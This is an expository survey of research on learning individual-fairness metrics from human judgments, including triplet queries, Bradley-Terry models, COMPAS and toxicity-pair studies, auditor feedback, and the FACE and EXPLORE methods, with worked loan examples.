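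The bounds can reverse the arbiter's judgment. Suppose the first two people are really 0.45 apart, while the second and third are 0.35 apart. The arbiter finds the second person more similar to the third, but the submetric puts the second person 0.05 from the first and 0.35 from the third. This breaks no guarantee, since individual fairness never requires treating dissimilar people differently. Ilvento is still uneasy about it, and gives the example of a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently.

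This approach depends on the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues did not require of a fair metric. Human judgments may well violate it. An admissions officer might place an all-rounder 0.1 from a gifted mathematician and 0.1 from a gifted writer, yet place the mathematician and the writer 0.6 apart. With the mathematician as representative, the bound on the distance between the all-rounder and the writer is 0.5, five times the officer's answer, and an overestimate is the dangerous kind of error.

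### Sorting first and asking for numbers later

Ilvento reduces the number of numerical queries below 999 by first sorting people by their distance from r. The designer builds the sorted list with triplet queries, each comparing two people's distances from r. To place a new person, the designer compares them with the person in the middle of the list, then with the person in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sorting N people this way takes on the order of N log N triplet queries, or about 10,000 for 1,000 people.

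Next, the designer asks for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people on the list. If the two distances differ by no more than α, everyone in between must also fall in that range, and the designer assigns them all the smaller distance. If they differ by more, the designer splits the list in half and repeats this on each half.

For a fixed α, the number of numerical queries grows logarithmically with N. With 1,000 people and an α of 0.05, about 33 queries are enough if distances from r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If people are bunched at certain distances, more queries are needed, but the total is at most roughly 130 because fewer than 20 ranges at any stage can be wider than 0.05.

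The definition of a submetric needs the allowance α because rounding the distances down can make an estimate too large. With an α of 0.1, the people at 0.2 and 0.25 both get the label 0.2, and the third person keeps 0.6. The bound for the second and third people rises from 0.35 to 0.4. If their true distance is 0.35, the estimate is 0.05 too large, which is within the allowance.

The sort assumes that the arbiter always ranks two distances correctly, however small the difference between them. A single wrong comparison can put a person in the wrong half of the list. Ilvento also analyses a version in which the arbiter may say that two distances are too close to call and may give slightly inaccurate numbers. For a fixed level of precision, the number of numerical queries needed then does not grow with the size of the population, but the final distances have larger errors. This version still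 assumes that the arbiter correctly ranks distances that clearly differ.

### Adding representatives

A representative r gives good lower bounds for pairs that include someone near r, because the bound falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from r to the nearer person. Suppose the first two people in the example are truly 0.45 apart, and the designer adds a second representative 0.05 from the first person. The pair's lower bound then rises from 0.05 to at least 0.35. Each representative gives a lower bound for every pair, and the designer keeps the largest, which is still a valid lower bound.

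More representatives mean more lists to sort. The designer can merge the lists by asking the arbiter to compare two separate pairs, for example whether x is closer to r than y is to s. After the merge, one round of numerical queries covers all the lists, so the number of numerical queries grows with the logarithm of the number of representatives.

The number of representatives needed depends on how tightly people cluster. Ilvento considers people who have at least a share b of the population within some distance γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random sample of (1/b) ln(1/(bδ)) representatives will include one within 3γ of every such person. This guarantee can be weak. In an example with points in a square, 31% of the points have at least 4% of all points within a distance of 0.1. Covering them with 95% probability takes about 155 representatives under this formula, and the bounds can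 still fall short by up to 0.6. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and expects better results from choosing each new representative away from the existing ones.

### People the arbiter never saw

So far the submetric covers only the people on the list. For a new applicant, the designer needs to predict what the arbiter would have said. Ilvento breaks this prediction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is within 0.1 of the representative, within 0.2, or within 0.3. A separate classifier learns to answer each question from people's features, using the sorted and labelled list as training data.

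If the classifiers output no, no and yes for a new applicant, the distance lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the method rounds it down to 0.2. If the outputs conflict, such as yes for 0.2 but no for 0.3, the method picks the threshold that agrees with the most classifiers. With several representatives, it repeats this for each one and keeps the largest bound, as before.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for people on the list. With high probability, only a small share of random pairs have a learned distance that exceeds the true one by more than the gap between neighbouring thresholds. This is close to Rothblum and Yona's relaxation. The guarantee also requires that a classifier can learn every threshold from the available features, which Ilvento does not establish for any real task. If arbiters agree with each other but the classifiers cannot learn to imitate them, Ilvento sees this as a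 possible sign that a human should keep making the decision.

The questions may also cause practical problems. Comparing hundreds of people with the same representative could anchor the arbiter's judgment on that person. Sometimes a file has too little information to judge. For example, a college applicant's missing year of school could mean an illness or a suspension. Ilvento also suggests a check for hidden bias. The designer asks the arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular answer. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters answer the same query with the attribute removed or changed, and a different answer should be investigated.

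### Arbiters who make mistakes

No arbiter can hold a whole college application in mind while comparing it with another. Ilvento suggests that arbiters probably compare applicants on a few underlying qualities, such as talent and work ethic. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) base their method on a stricter version of this idea. They assume that the fair metric is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K has a low rank r, so K = AAᵀ for a matrix A with only r columns. Under this assumption, the arbiter compares people on r weighted sums of their features.

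In return for this assumption, they do without numerical queries and let the arbiter make mistakes. One of their examples is a radiologist who decides whether chest X-ray i is more similar to j or to k in its evidence of pneumonia. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons from 1952. The probability that the arbiter finds j closer to i than k is

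1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

The arbiter is equally likely to choose either j or k when both are equally far from i, and is almost always right when one is much farther away.

In the loan example, applicant 2 is at distance 0 from applicant 1 and 0.5 from applicant 3. Under the model, an arbiter would pick applicant 1 as more similar only 56% of the time. If applicant 3 were at distance 2, the arbiter would pick applicant 1 98% of the time. Because the error rate depends on the distances, the algorithm can recover their scale without numerical queries.

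The algorithm searches for the A that makes the observed answers most probable. Restricting A to r columns makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent (repeated small steps that improve the fit) can get stuck or converge slowly from a bad starting point. Olson and colleagues proved that the problem is well behaved close to the true answer, so they focus mostly on finding a good starting point.

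To estimate A, the method runs a random walk for each person i over the other people. The walk tends to move from j to k when the arbiter has judged k to be farther from i. In the long run it visits each person j in proportion to exp(d²(i, j)), so the logarithm of the visiting frequency gives the squared distance from i to j plus an unknown constant. These values form a table. Centring its rows and columns removes the constants, and an eigenvector calculation turns the result into a first estimate of A, which gradient descent then refines.

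After T steps with n people, the error in the estimated K is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term vanishes quickly, and the second halves when the number of people doubles. However, the analysis assumes that the arbiter answers a fixed share of all possible triplet queries, so doubling the number of people requires about eight times as many answers. The constant is also unknown, and the theory treats the number of features as fixed while the population grows, so the bound gives little information about the accuracy for any particular number of people.

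The learned metric can overestimate or underestimate distances, but only overestimates threaten fairness. Suppose the learned A differs from the true one by 0.05, and two people's features are 1 apart in a direction that the true metric ignores. Their true distance is 0, but their learned distance can be as much as 0.05, so a classifier could treat this comparable pair slightly differently. A designer could subtract a safety margin, as in Ilvento's method, but would have to guess its size because the theorem does not specify the constant.

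### What the simulated answers show

Olson and colleagues simulated all the similarity judgments in their experiments instead of collecting them from people. For each dataset, they drew a random matrix of rank 3, treated it as the true metric and simulated an arbiter who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Some of the datasets are artificial, and others describe real people, including respondents to a US census survey, credit card customers in Taiwan and participants in a US health survey.

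The artificial datasets have 120 people with 20 features each, which gives 120 × 119 × 118, or about 1.7 million, ordered triplets. The simulated arbiter answered each one with probability one half, giving roughly 840,000 answers. At ten seconds per answer, a human would need about 2,300 hours. Ilvento's sort would need about 830 triplet queries for one representative among 120 people, or about 100,000 if everyone served as a representative, but it cannot handle wrong answers. The theory of Jain and colleagues suggests that far fewer answers could be enough here too, but the experiments do not test this because they always used half of all triplets.

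With this many answers, the estimated matrix came close to the true one on every dataset. Olson and colleagues then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and tested it under both that metric and the true one. They measured fairness as the average factor by which the network's loss changes when an auditing program swaps a person for a similar one on whom the network performs badly, so values close to 1 are good.

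| Dataset | Ratio under the estimated metric | Ratio under the true metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, unequal variances | 1.0066 | 1.0032 | 0.34% |
| Artificial, correlated features | 1.0022 | 0.9962 | 0.60% |
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 0.19% |
| Credit card default | 0.9982 | 1.0028 | 0.46% |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 | 0.14% |

All five differences are below 1%, so a network that looks fair under the estimated metric looks about as fair under the true one. It is less clear that the learned metric is responsible for that fairness, because Olson and colleagues report no results for a network trained without the fairness constraint. If such a network also scored close to 1, the small differences would be weak evidence that the learned metric helps. Half of the ratios in the table are below 1, meaning the swaps did not raise the average loss, which suggests that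 the test was not very demanding.

Nine further settings gave similar results, with one exception. On data about crime in US communities, the ratios were 1.11 and 1.18, a difference of 6.2%. The two metrics agree less on the most unfairly treated pair. On one artificial dataset, the largest gap in outputs relative to distance was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one. On the credit card data, the two figures were 2.5 and 0.9, a difference of 160%. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the instability of a maximum over many pairs, some of them very close together. That is a good reason to prefer an average as a measurement, but the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair.

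These experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric from noisy answers if the metric and the noise have the assumed form. They provide no evidence about what a human arbiter's metric looks like. For instance, a random matrix need not ignore race or sex, both of which are among the original features in the employment data.

### Former jurors rate defendants

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt with real people. It used data about COMPAS, software that helps US judges with bail decisions by scoring defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the scores and later records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers recruited 29 Americans online who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks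 and did not rush. Each went through the same 200 defendants, which took about 71 minutes on average.

Participants rated each defendant separately, using a five-point scale for how likely the defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether they would grant bail. Wang and colleagues derived comparisons from these absolute ratings because organisations already hold many such records, whereas triplet answers usually have to be collected from scratch. If three defendants had ratings of 2, 3 and 5, for example, the first counted as more similar to the second than to the third.

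They tried three metric-learning algorithms, including Xing and colleagues' method, on ten random splits of the defendants, each with 140 for training and 60 for testing. The learned metrics were only slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the nearest neighbours. According to a chart of the results, they were clearly better at predicting the derived triplets.

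The results reported with spreads come from a different test, in which the metric had to reproduce the COMPAS tool's own scores. The table gives the share of triplets each distance got wrong. A larger minimum gap leaves only the easier triplets, in which the second and third defendants' scores are further apart.

| Minimum gap in test triplets | Ordinary distance | Learned, training gap 0 | Learned, training gap 2 |
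|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.037 | 0.39 ± 0.041 | 0.38 ± 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.40 ± 0.027 | 0.39 ± 0.032 | 0.37 ± 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 0.31 ± 0.045 | 0.30 ± 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.31 ± 0.033 | 0.29 ± 0.060 | 0.29 ± 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues' learned metrics have lower error than ordinary distance in every row, but the improvement is at most 0.05 and the spreads overlap each time, which doesn't support their claim to beat it "by a large margin". Even the best learned metric gets 29% of the triplets wrong, while guessing would get about half wrong.

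The bigger problem is that the ratings measure predictions of reoffending rather than judgments of fairness. Participants estimated the risk of reoffending, and they gained 10 cents for every bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost 10 cents for every one that did not. A participant who wants the bonus should therefore use a defendant's age, sex or neighbourhood if it helps to predict reoffending, whether or not they think that is fair. The resulting metric places two defendants close together when people expect them to behave alike.

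Equal risk is a defensible criterion for treating two defendants as similar in a bail decision, but it leaves little reason to ask jurors, because records of who reoffended measure risk more directly. The participants' bail decisions were right only 62.4% of the time. Participants also differed in how they acted on their own ratings. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, some participants granted bail to nobody and one granted it to 76.5%.

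The 20 jurors supplied 4,000 ratings, which may be enough to fit a matrix, but they are also a small group to represent society. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) cites an average of 224 participants for online experiments at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

### Asking about fairness directly

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) returned to the COMPAS data and asked ten annotators a better question: should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly? The instructions defined similar defendants as people for whom significantly different scores would be unfair. Each annotator judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, using cards that left out race. Agreement was moderate, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.55 and 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

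Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance to the majority votes for each group. The fit assumes that a pair at distance 1 is equally likely to count as similar or not, so distance 1 marks the border of similarity. A second study measured how large a gap in treatment people will accept. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents saw pairs of defendants from their own racial group that the fitted metric classed as similar, with a risk score from 0 to 1 for each defendant. The median respondent's tipping point was a gap of 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. When the answers are summarised another way, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and Shah does not claim that the groups differ.

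This addresses a limitation of the triplet methods, which don't specify how much two people's outcomes may differ. But the annotators compared only defendants of the same race, either Black or white. Shah points out that such constraints would allow a system to score everyone in one group 0 and everyone in the other 1. The study collected no comparisons across groups, which are the ones for which Dwork and colleagues most wanted human insight.

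Another study on criminal justice examined which features the metric should ignore. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. One defendant in each pair was labeled "low risk" and the other "high risk", and participants judged whether this was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, while the others also saw either race, sex or age. If similarity in criminal history is the right standard, people should call the different labels unfair. If more people called them fair after seeing race, that would suggest that race was distorting their judgments of similarity and that the metric should leave it out.

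The share of "fair" answers was 54% without demographic information, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. None of the differences was statistically significant. In the written explanations, participants who mentioned race mostly said it should not matter, while many who mentioned age used it to defend the different labels, often arguing that a younger person has more time to offend again. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should take account of age and sex but ignore race. The experiment alone does not support excluding only race, and for age they also rely on US law, under which distinctions by age face less strict scrutiny than those by race or sex.

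Even when participants saw only criminal histories, they answered "fair" 54% of the time, accepting opposite outcomes for two supposedly similar people. By the study's own logic, every such answer counts against the similarity measure. Either the pairs were less alike than the designers thought, or many people do not believe in individual fairness.

### Pairs of similar sentences

A toxic-comment filter should not treat a remark about Muslims more harshly than the same remark about Christians. Researchers usually produce such pairs by swapping words from a list, but a swap can change a comment's meaning. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a complaint that a film is "so old". Replacing "old" with "gay" turns the harmless complaint into a slur, so a filter should treat the two differently.

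The study generated pairs of comments in three ways: with word lists, with a model trained to rewrite mentions of one group as mentions of another, and by asking the language model GPT-3 to do the rewriting. The 720 pairs swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and white people. Nine online workers judged whether the two comments in each pair deserved the same treatment from a content moderator. Depending on the method, workers called different treatment unfair in 83% to 86% of individual answers, and a majority of workers did so for 94% to 98% of the pairs.

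Asking people about every pair would cost too much, so Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judgments. They collected labels for about 5,500 pairs from a larger pool, focusing on those with the least certain predictions. They then tested the classifier on 500 pairs, 79% of which deserved equal treatment according to most annotators. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair) was 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%. It identified fewer than half of the pairs that people thought a filter could treat differently. In many of the pairs it did identify, "boys" or "man" had been replaced with the name of a religious or ethnic group, which can make an innocent remark sound like mockery.

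The labels were part of the difficulty. Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that a single worker had marked as deserving equal treatment, and the majority disagreed with the original label for 47% of them.

They then trained toxicity filters to give both comments in a pair similar outputs. On test pairs that people had judged to deserve equal treatment, an ordinary filter gave both comments the same label 82.1% of the time. Training on pairs from the longer of two word lists raised this to 95.8%, and training on the full set of generated pairs raised it to 96.5%. Using the learned classifier to remove unsuitable pairs first raised it to 97.4%, a gain within the margin of error. Balanced accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell from 88.2% to 85.9% with or without this step. People judged most of the generated pairs to be sensible, but the classifier that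 modeled their judgments added little, probably because there were few bad pairs to remove.

When Dorner and colleagues deliberately added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one, weeding out bad pairs raised accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%. This improvement is uncertain because the 71.1% figure has a margin of error of 17 points.

They warn against using their labels in high-stakes systems, because the workers disagreed substantially and were neither experts nor the people affected. A majority vote also hides the minority's view. They mention the alternative of requiring equal treatment whenever at least one person thinks it necessary. Ilvento similarly proposes keeping the smaller of the arbiters' numbers when they disagree slightly about a distance. Both rules err towards treating people alike. For the 720 pairs, the first rule would require equal treatment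 in at least the 94% to 98% that already pass by majority vote, and possibly in some where the swapped word has turned the comment into an insult.

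## Learning from reported violations and partial comparisons

Triplet queries and submetrics are ways to reconstruct an arbiter's distances before a lender makes any decisions. The lender can also start making decisions and let someone object to the unfair ones. The objector only has to point to two applicants whose chances of approval differ too much for how similar they are, without stating a distance.

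### Objections that reveal a metric

Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) studied this idea in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, for a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't express it as a formula. In each round of decisions, k applicants arrive and the lender gives each one a probability of receiving a loan. The regulator then reports every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much.

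Gillen and colleagues assume the regulator's distance is a Mahalanobis distance, so every report gives information about the same matrix K. An objection means the lender overestimated a distance. If the lender used the whole gap that its estimate allowed and the regulator did not object, the estimate was not too large. If the lender used only part of the gap, the lack of an objection doesn't show whether the estimate was too large, so the algorithm learns nothing from that pair.

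Suppose the lender in the loan example is unsure only about the weight on the neighbourhood score. It starts with ordinary distance, which allows applicants 1 and 2 a gap of 0.7. The regulator objects because it thinks neighbourhood should not count. If the lender halves the allowed gap after each objection and always gives the two applicants the largest gap allowed, seven of its gaps will exceed 0.01, and only three more will exceed 0.001.

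With k applicants per round and p features, the number of pairs that the lender treats unfairly by more than ε is at most on the order of k²p² log(p/ε), no matter how many rounds there are. This bound can still be large. With 10 applicants per round and 20 features, k²p² is 40,000, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unstated constant. The lender's total earnings fall short of the best fair policy's by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

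The fairness requirement applies only between applicants in the same round. Otherwise, the lender would always have to stay consistent with choices it made before it knew anything about the metric. The regulator must check every pair of applicants in each round, which means 45 pairs for 10 applicants, and its reports must be complete and consistent with a single matrix. Gillen and colleagues left open whether weaker reports would be enough.

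### An auditor who names one pair

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, showed that a lender can learn from reported fairness violations without estimating a distance between applicants. In each round, an auditor names one unfairly treated pair, if there is one. The auditor's judgments of distance must be non-negative and symmetric, but they don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality and may change from round to round.

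The algorithm turns each objection into invented training data. Suppose the auditor objects that applicant 2 had a much better chance than applicant 1. The algorithm adds C copies of applicant 2 labelled as having defaulted and C copies of applicant 1 labelled as having repaid. It then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the enlarged dataset, which narrows the gap between the two applicants' chances to reduce its errors. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of applicants and ε is the difference between the auditor's tolerance and the stricter one that defines the fair policies used for comparison. With 10 applicants and an ε of 0.1, that means at least 110 copies of each person.

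After T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation is at most on the order of √T, provided that the lender is no more accurate over the rounds without violations than the best policy that is fair in every round. The 2022 version of the paper adds this assumption and corrects an error in the original proof. Without the assumption, extra accuracy in the rounds without violations could offset the penalties from violations elsewhere. Bechavod and colleagues expect it to hold when rounds resemble one another or when the auditor's views fit well with accurate prediction. It is less secure where a fairness constraint matters most, which is when the auditor's views conflict with accurate prediction.

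A single auditor may also be biased. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, use a panel and count a violation when at least a chosen share of its members object to the same pair. With five members, a 20% threshold means one objection is enough, and a 100% threshold means all five must object. The members' task is the same at every threshold, so the lender can use one set of reports to compare several thresholds. Bechavod and Roth also drop the assumption that the lender eventually learns whether every applicant would have repaid, since in practice it learns this only about people who got a loan.

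*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any rule for combining opinions in which an extra objection can't cancel a violation, and the panel can change every round. The bound on violations over T rounds is on the order of T^(3/4), or T^(5/6) if the lender sees repayments only from people it approved. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 1,000 and 2,150 violations in 10,000 rounds. All of these results are theorems, and none of the papers tests the algorithms with human auditors.

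### Pairs that people name in advance

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, collected judgments from people. In their framework, a person compares two individuals and chooses one of four answers: treat them alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or impose no constraint.

A distance limits the gap between two applicants' approval probabilities but doesn't determine which applicant gets the higher one. With zero weight on neighbourhood, applicants 1 and 3 are 0.5 apart, so a lender could approve applicant 3 with probability 0.9 and applicant 1 with probability 0.4, even though applicant 1 has the better record. A judge can rule this out with the one-sided answer that applicant 1 should do at least as well as applicant 3.

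The answers don't have to fit any metric, and judges don't have to agree with each other. The algorithm allows every named pair a certain gap without penalty and caps the average excess beyond that gap, weighting each pair by the share of judges who want the constraint. It looks for the most accurate randomised classifier within these limits by repeatedly raising the penalties on violated pairs and retraining the classifier, then mixing the classifiers from all the rounds.

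Jung and colleagues tested this with 43 undergraduates and COMPAS data on 5,829 defendants, 46% of whom reoffended within two years. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the system should treat the two equally. The records they saw included race, age and sex, but not whether the person reoffended. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 cases, or about two thirds.

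Satisfying some students' answers raised the classifier's error much more than satisfying others'. Without constraints, the error was 0.32. For some students, a small increase in error removed much of the unfairness, while for others the best compromise was mixing the accurate classifier with random guesses. The highest error under the constraints was about 0.5, although predicting that nobody will reoffend satisfies every request for equal treatment with an error of 0.46. Error tended to be higher for students who named more pairs (a correlation of 0.69 when the allowed gap was 0.3), but it still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among those who named about 16 pairs.

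When Jung and colleagues pooled all 1,432 constraints, they could keep the error at its unconstrained minimum with an average violation of about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. The average alone doesn't establish this, since a gap of 0.25 on every pair would give the same figure. The students were not people affected by COMPAS, and the errors were measured on the same defendants used to train the algorithm. The study shows that the algorithm can work with real, conflicting answers, but not that the resulting classifier would be fair to new defendants.

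### Averages over many sets of pairs

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) starts from numerical distances for only a random sample of pairs. These distances can be noisy as long as they are correct on average, and the metric can have any form, even one too complex to learn.

The designer also chooses a collection of comparison sets. Each set contains pairs of people, such as all pairs of one applicant from S and one from T who both have a repayment record above 0.7. A predictor f satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set in the collection,

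average of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance and both averages are over the pairs in the set.

The sets need to be specific. Suppose the only set pairs everyone in one racial group with everyone in another, and the first group has better credit on average. The average distance is then large, so a lender could treat unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend large collections of overlapping sets, such as all the sets that a short decision tree can define.

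Large collections of sets are practical because the number of sampled distances grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Suppose every set contains at least 5% of the sampled pairs, τ is 0.1 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a million sets require about 34,000 distances, and a trillion require about 61,000. Kim and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable unless the predictions are nearly useless. Even so, 34,000 numerical judgments is a lot to ask of a panel, and Ilvento's method was designed to avoid most such questions.

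### Someone nobody reports

Most people will never appear in a report or a sample, so the value of these methods depends on how well they work for those people.

Under Gillen and colleagues' assumptions, that person does well. The regulator reports every violation, so if it doesn't object to an applicant's treatment, the lender treated them fairly compared with everyone else in their round. They also benefit from objections about other people. Once the lender has learned that neighbourhood has almost no weight, a new applicant from S gets the same protection as applicant 1. But if the regulator's judgments don't follow a Mahalanobis distance, as in the example of farm and car loans, the guarantee no longer applies.

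When the auditor names only one pair, not being named is much weaker evidence that an applicant was treated fairly, because the lender may have treated an unmentioned applicant just as badly. The remaining guarantee is statistical. If applicants come from a fixed population, the average of the lender's policies over T rounds is approximately fair to all but a small share of random pairs, and that share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, it falls to 1% after about 100 million rounds. Even then, in a population of a million, the lender could be treating 5,000 people unfairly relative to everyone else, because only about 1% of random pairs include any of them.

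The guarantee from Jung and colleagues also holds only on average over random pairs, with each violation weighted by the share of judges who would object to it. If only one judge in 43 thinks two people deserve equal treatment, a violation counts 1/43 as much as it would if all 43 thought so. An unusual applicant whose case few judges understand therefore gets little protection.

Under metric multifairness, a person's protection depends on whether some set in the collection describes their situation. Suppose one does, with an average distance of 0.02, and τ is 0.03. The average gap in predictions, which range from −1 to 1, is then at most 0.05. This guarantees that at least half the pairs in the set have gaps of at most 0.1, but the tightest limit it guarantees for 90% of the pairs is 0.5. A person can be in one of the remaining 10% of pairs, for which there is no useful limit.

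### What a lender gives up without a metric

If a method doesn't assume a metric, people can give judgments that no metric fits, but the limits they set for some pairs still restrict the outcomes for others. Suppose an admissions officer says that an all-rounder's chance of admission can differ by at most 0.1 from a gifted mathematician's and by at most 0.1 from a gifted writer's. The mathematician's and writer's chances can then differ by at most 0.2, even if the officer would accept a difference of 0.6.

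A panel's ability to handle disagreement is also useful only if people report their own views. Nguyen and colleagues paid participants bonuses for fairness judgments that agreed with common sense, to encourage careful answers. Such bonuses give participants a reason to hide their disagreements.

The larger loss is that the lender has no distance to publish or reuse, so it lacks the public, shared metric that Dwork and colleagues wanted. Anyone can check whether a published matrix gives zero weight to neighbourhood, but a reader of a list of 1,432 pairs has to guess the reason for each. An objection is also hard to reuse, because it shows only that one gap was too large for one pair, and a smaller gap might be unfair too. A second lender would need its own auditor. Even Gillen and colleagues' algorithm can leave large errors in distances that never limited the first lender's decisions, and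 those errors might affect a lender with different aims.

Shah fills in some of the missing comparisons by treating the named pairs as edges in a graph, where the length of each edge is the gap that people will accept. The largest permitted gap between any two people is then the length of the shortest path between them, up to a maximum of 1. If two people have scores of 0 and 0.4 and the permitted gap is 0.1, the smallest repair changes their scores to 0.15 and 0.25. Someone who is in none of the named pairs keeps their old score, even if it is unfair.

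Changing scores to satisfy a new judgment can violate an old one. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and neighbours in this order may differ by at most 1/3. A new standard then limits the gap to 1/6 within the first two and within the last two. Moving every score by 1/12 can meet the new standard, but this widens the middle gap to 1/2, which violates the old one. Meeting both standards requires moving some scores by 1/6. With n people, keeping the old standard can make the necessary change up to n/2 times as large.

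Shah also compared ways of meeting the median respondents' tolerances on the COMPAS data. The Brier loss in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| Risk scores | Accuracy | Violations | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10 | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the respondents' tolerances | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| First row, with all gaps halved | 68.1% | 2.0% | 0.224 |
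| First row, with all gaps cut to a tenth | 68.1% | 0.0% | 0.244 |

The last row meets every tolerance in the test by squeezing all the scores towards 0.5. Its Brier loss is close to 0.25, the loss from giving everyone a score of 0.5. A court that detains everyone with a score above 0.5 would make the same decisions with these scores as with those in the first row.

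## Removing sensitive directions from an existing embedding

Many systems start from an embedding trained for another purpose, such as a language model's vector for a job applicant's CV, and these embeddings usually contain traces of gender or race. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues keep the existing embedding and learn a Mahalanobis distance on top of it. A designer can publish the resulting matrix for others to reuse, which a lender working without a metric cannot do.

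"Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data" proposes two methods. FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) learns from groups of comparable people or words. EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) learns from pairs that a human judge has labelled comparable or not comparable.

### FACE

FACE assumes that each person's embedding φ is the sum of three parts:

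φ = Au + Bv + ε.

Here u is the person's sensitive attributes, v is the task-relevant attributes, and ε is noise. The matrices A and B determine how u and v affect the embedding. The sensitive directions are those in which the embedding moves when only u changes. Nobody observes u, v, A or B.

Comparable people have nearly the same v. If we subtract one person's embedding from the other's, the relevant parts almost cancel:

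φ₁ − φ₂ ≈ A(u₁ − u₂) + noise.

The difference between the embeddings in a comparable pair therefore points mostly in sensitive directions. For larger groups, FACE subtracts the group's average from each embedding, which has the same effect.

FACE then stacks these differences in a table and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the differences are largest overall, then the direction at right angles to it in which they are next largest, and so on. The designer chooses a number k, and FACE removes the first k directions. If the columns of U are these k directions, the matrix for the Mahalanobis distance is K = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The distance then ignores differences along the k directions and fully counts differences at right angles to them.

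Suppose the designer in the loan example has three comparable pairs, whose repayment records and neighbourhood scores differ by (0, 0.7), (0.1, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.8). The squared differences add up to 0.02 for the record and 1.49 for the neighbourhood score, and the top direction, about (−0.014, 1.0), is almost entirely the neighbourhood score. With k = 1, FACE removes this direction, and each applicant's new embedding is approximately r + 0.014n. Applicants 1 and 2, who were 0.7 apart, are now about 0.01 apart, while applicants 2 and 3 are still 0.5 apart. With k = 2, FACE would remove both directions and put all applicants at the same point.

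FACE removes whatever separates comparable people, which may include more than a proxy for the sensitive attribute. Suppose, as before, that an injustice has lowered every record in group T by 0.2. If the designer allows for this, an applicant from S at (0.9, 0.2) is comparable to one from T at (0.7, 0.9), and the pair differs by (−0.2, 0.7). Removing that direction gives the embedding 0.96r + 0.27n. This puts both applicants at the same point because it gives credit for living in T's neighbourhoods.

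### EXPLORE

EXPLORE assumes that the chance of a judge calling a pair comparable depends on the distance d between the two people under the matrix K:

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d²)).

The probability is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.04 at distance 2. EXPLORE searches for the K that makes the judges' labels most probable. This is a form of logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting yes-or-no answers. The objective is concave, so the search can find the best K. After each step, EXPLORE replaces K with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix, so that no squared distance is negative.

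Unlike FACE, EXPLORE needs examples of people who are not comparable. If judges called every pair comparable, a matrix of zeros would fit their labels perfectly. Suppose the designer adds applicants 2 and 3, who differ by (0.5, 0), as an incomparable pair alongside the three comparable ones. The best-fitting diagonal matrix then gives neighbourhood zero weight and the repayment record a weight of about 15.

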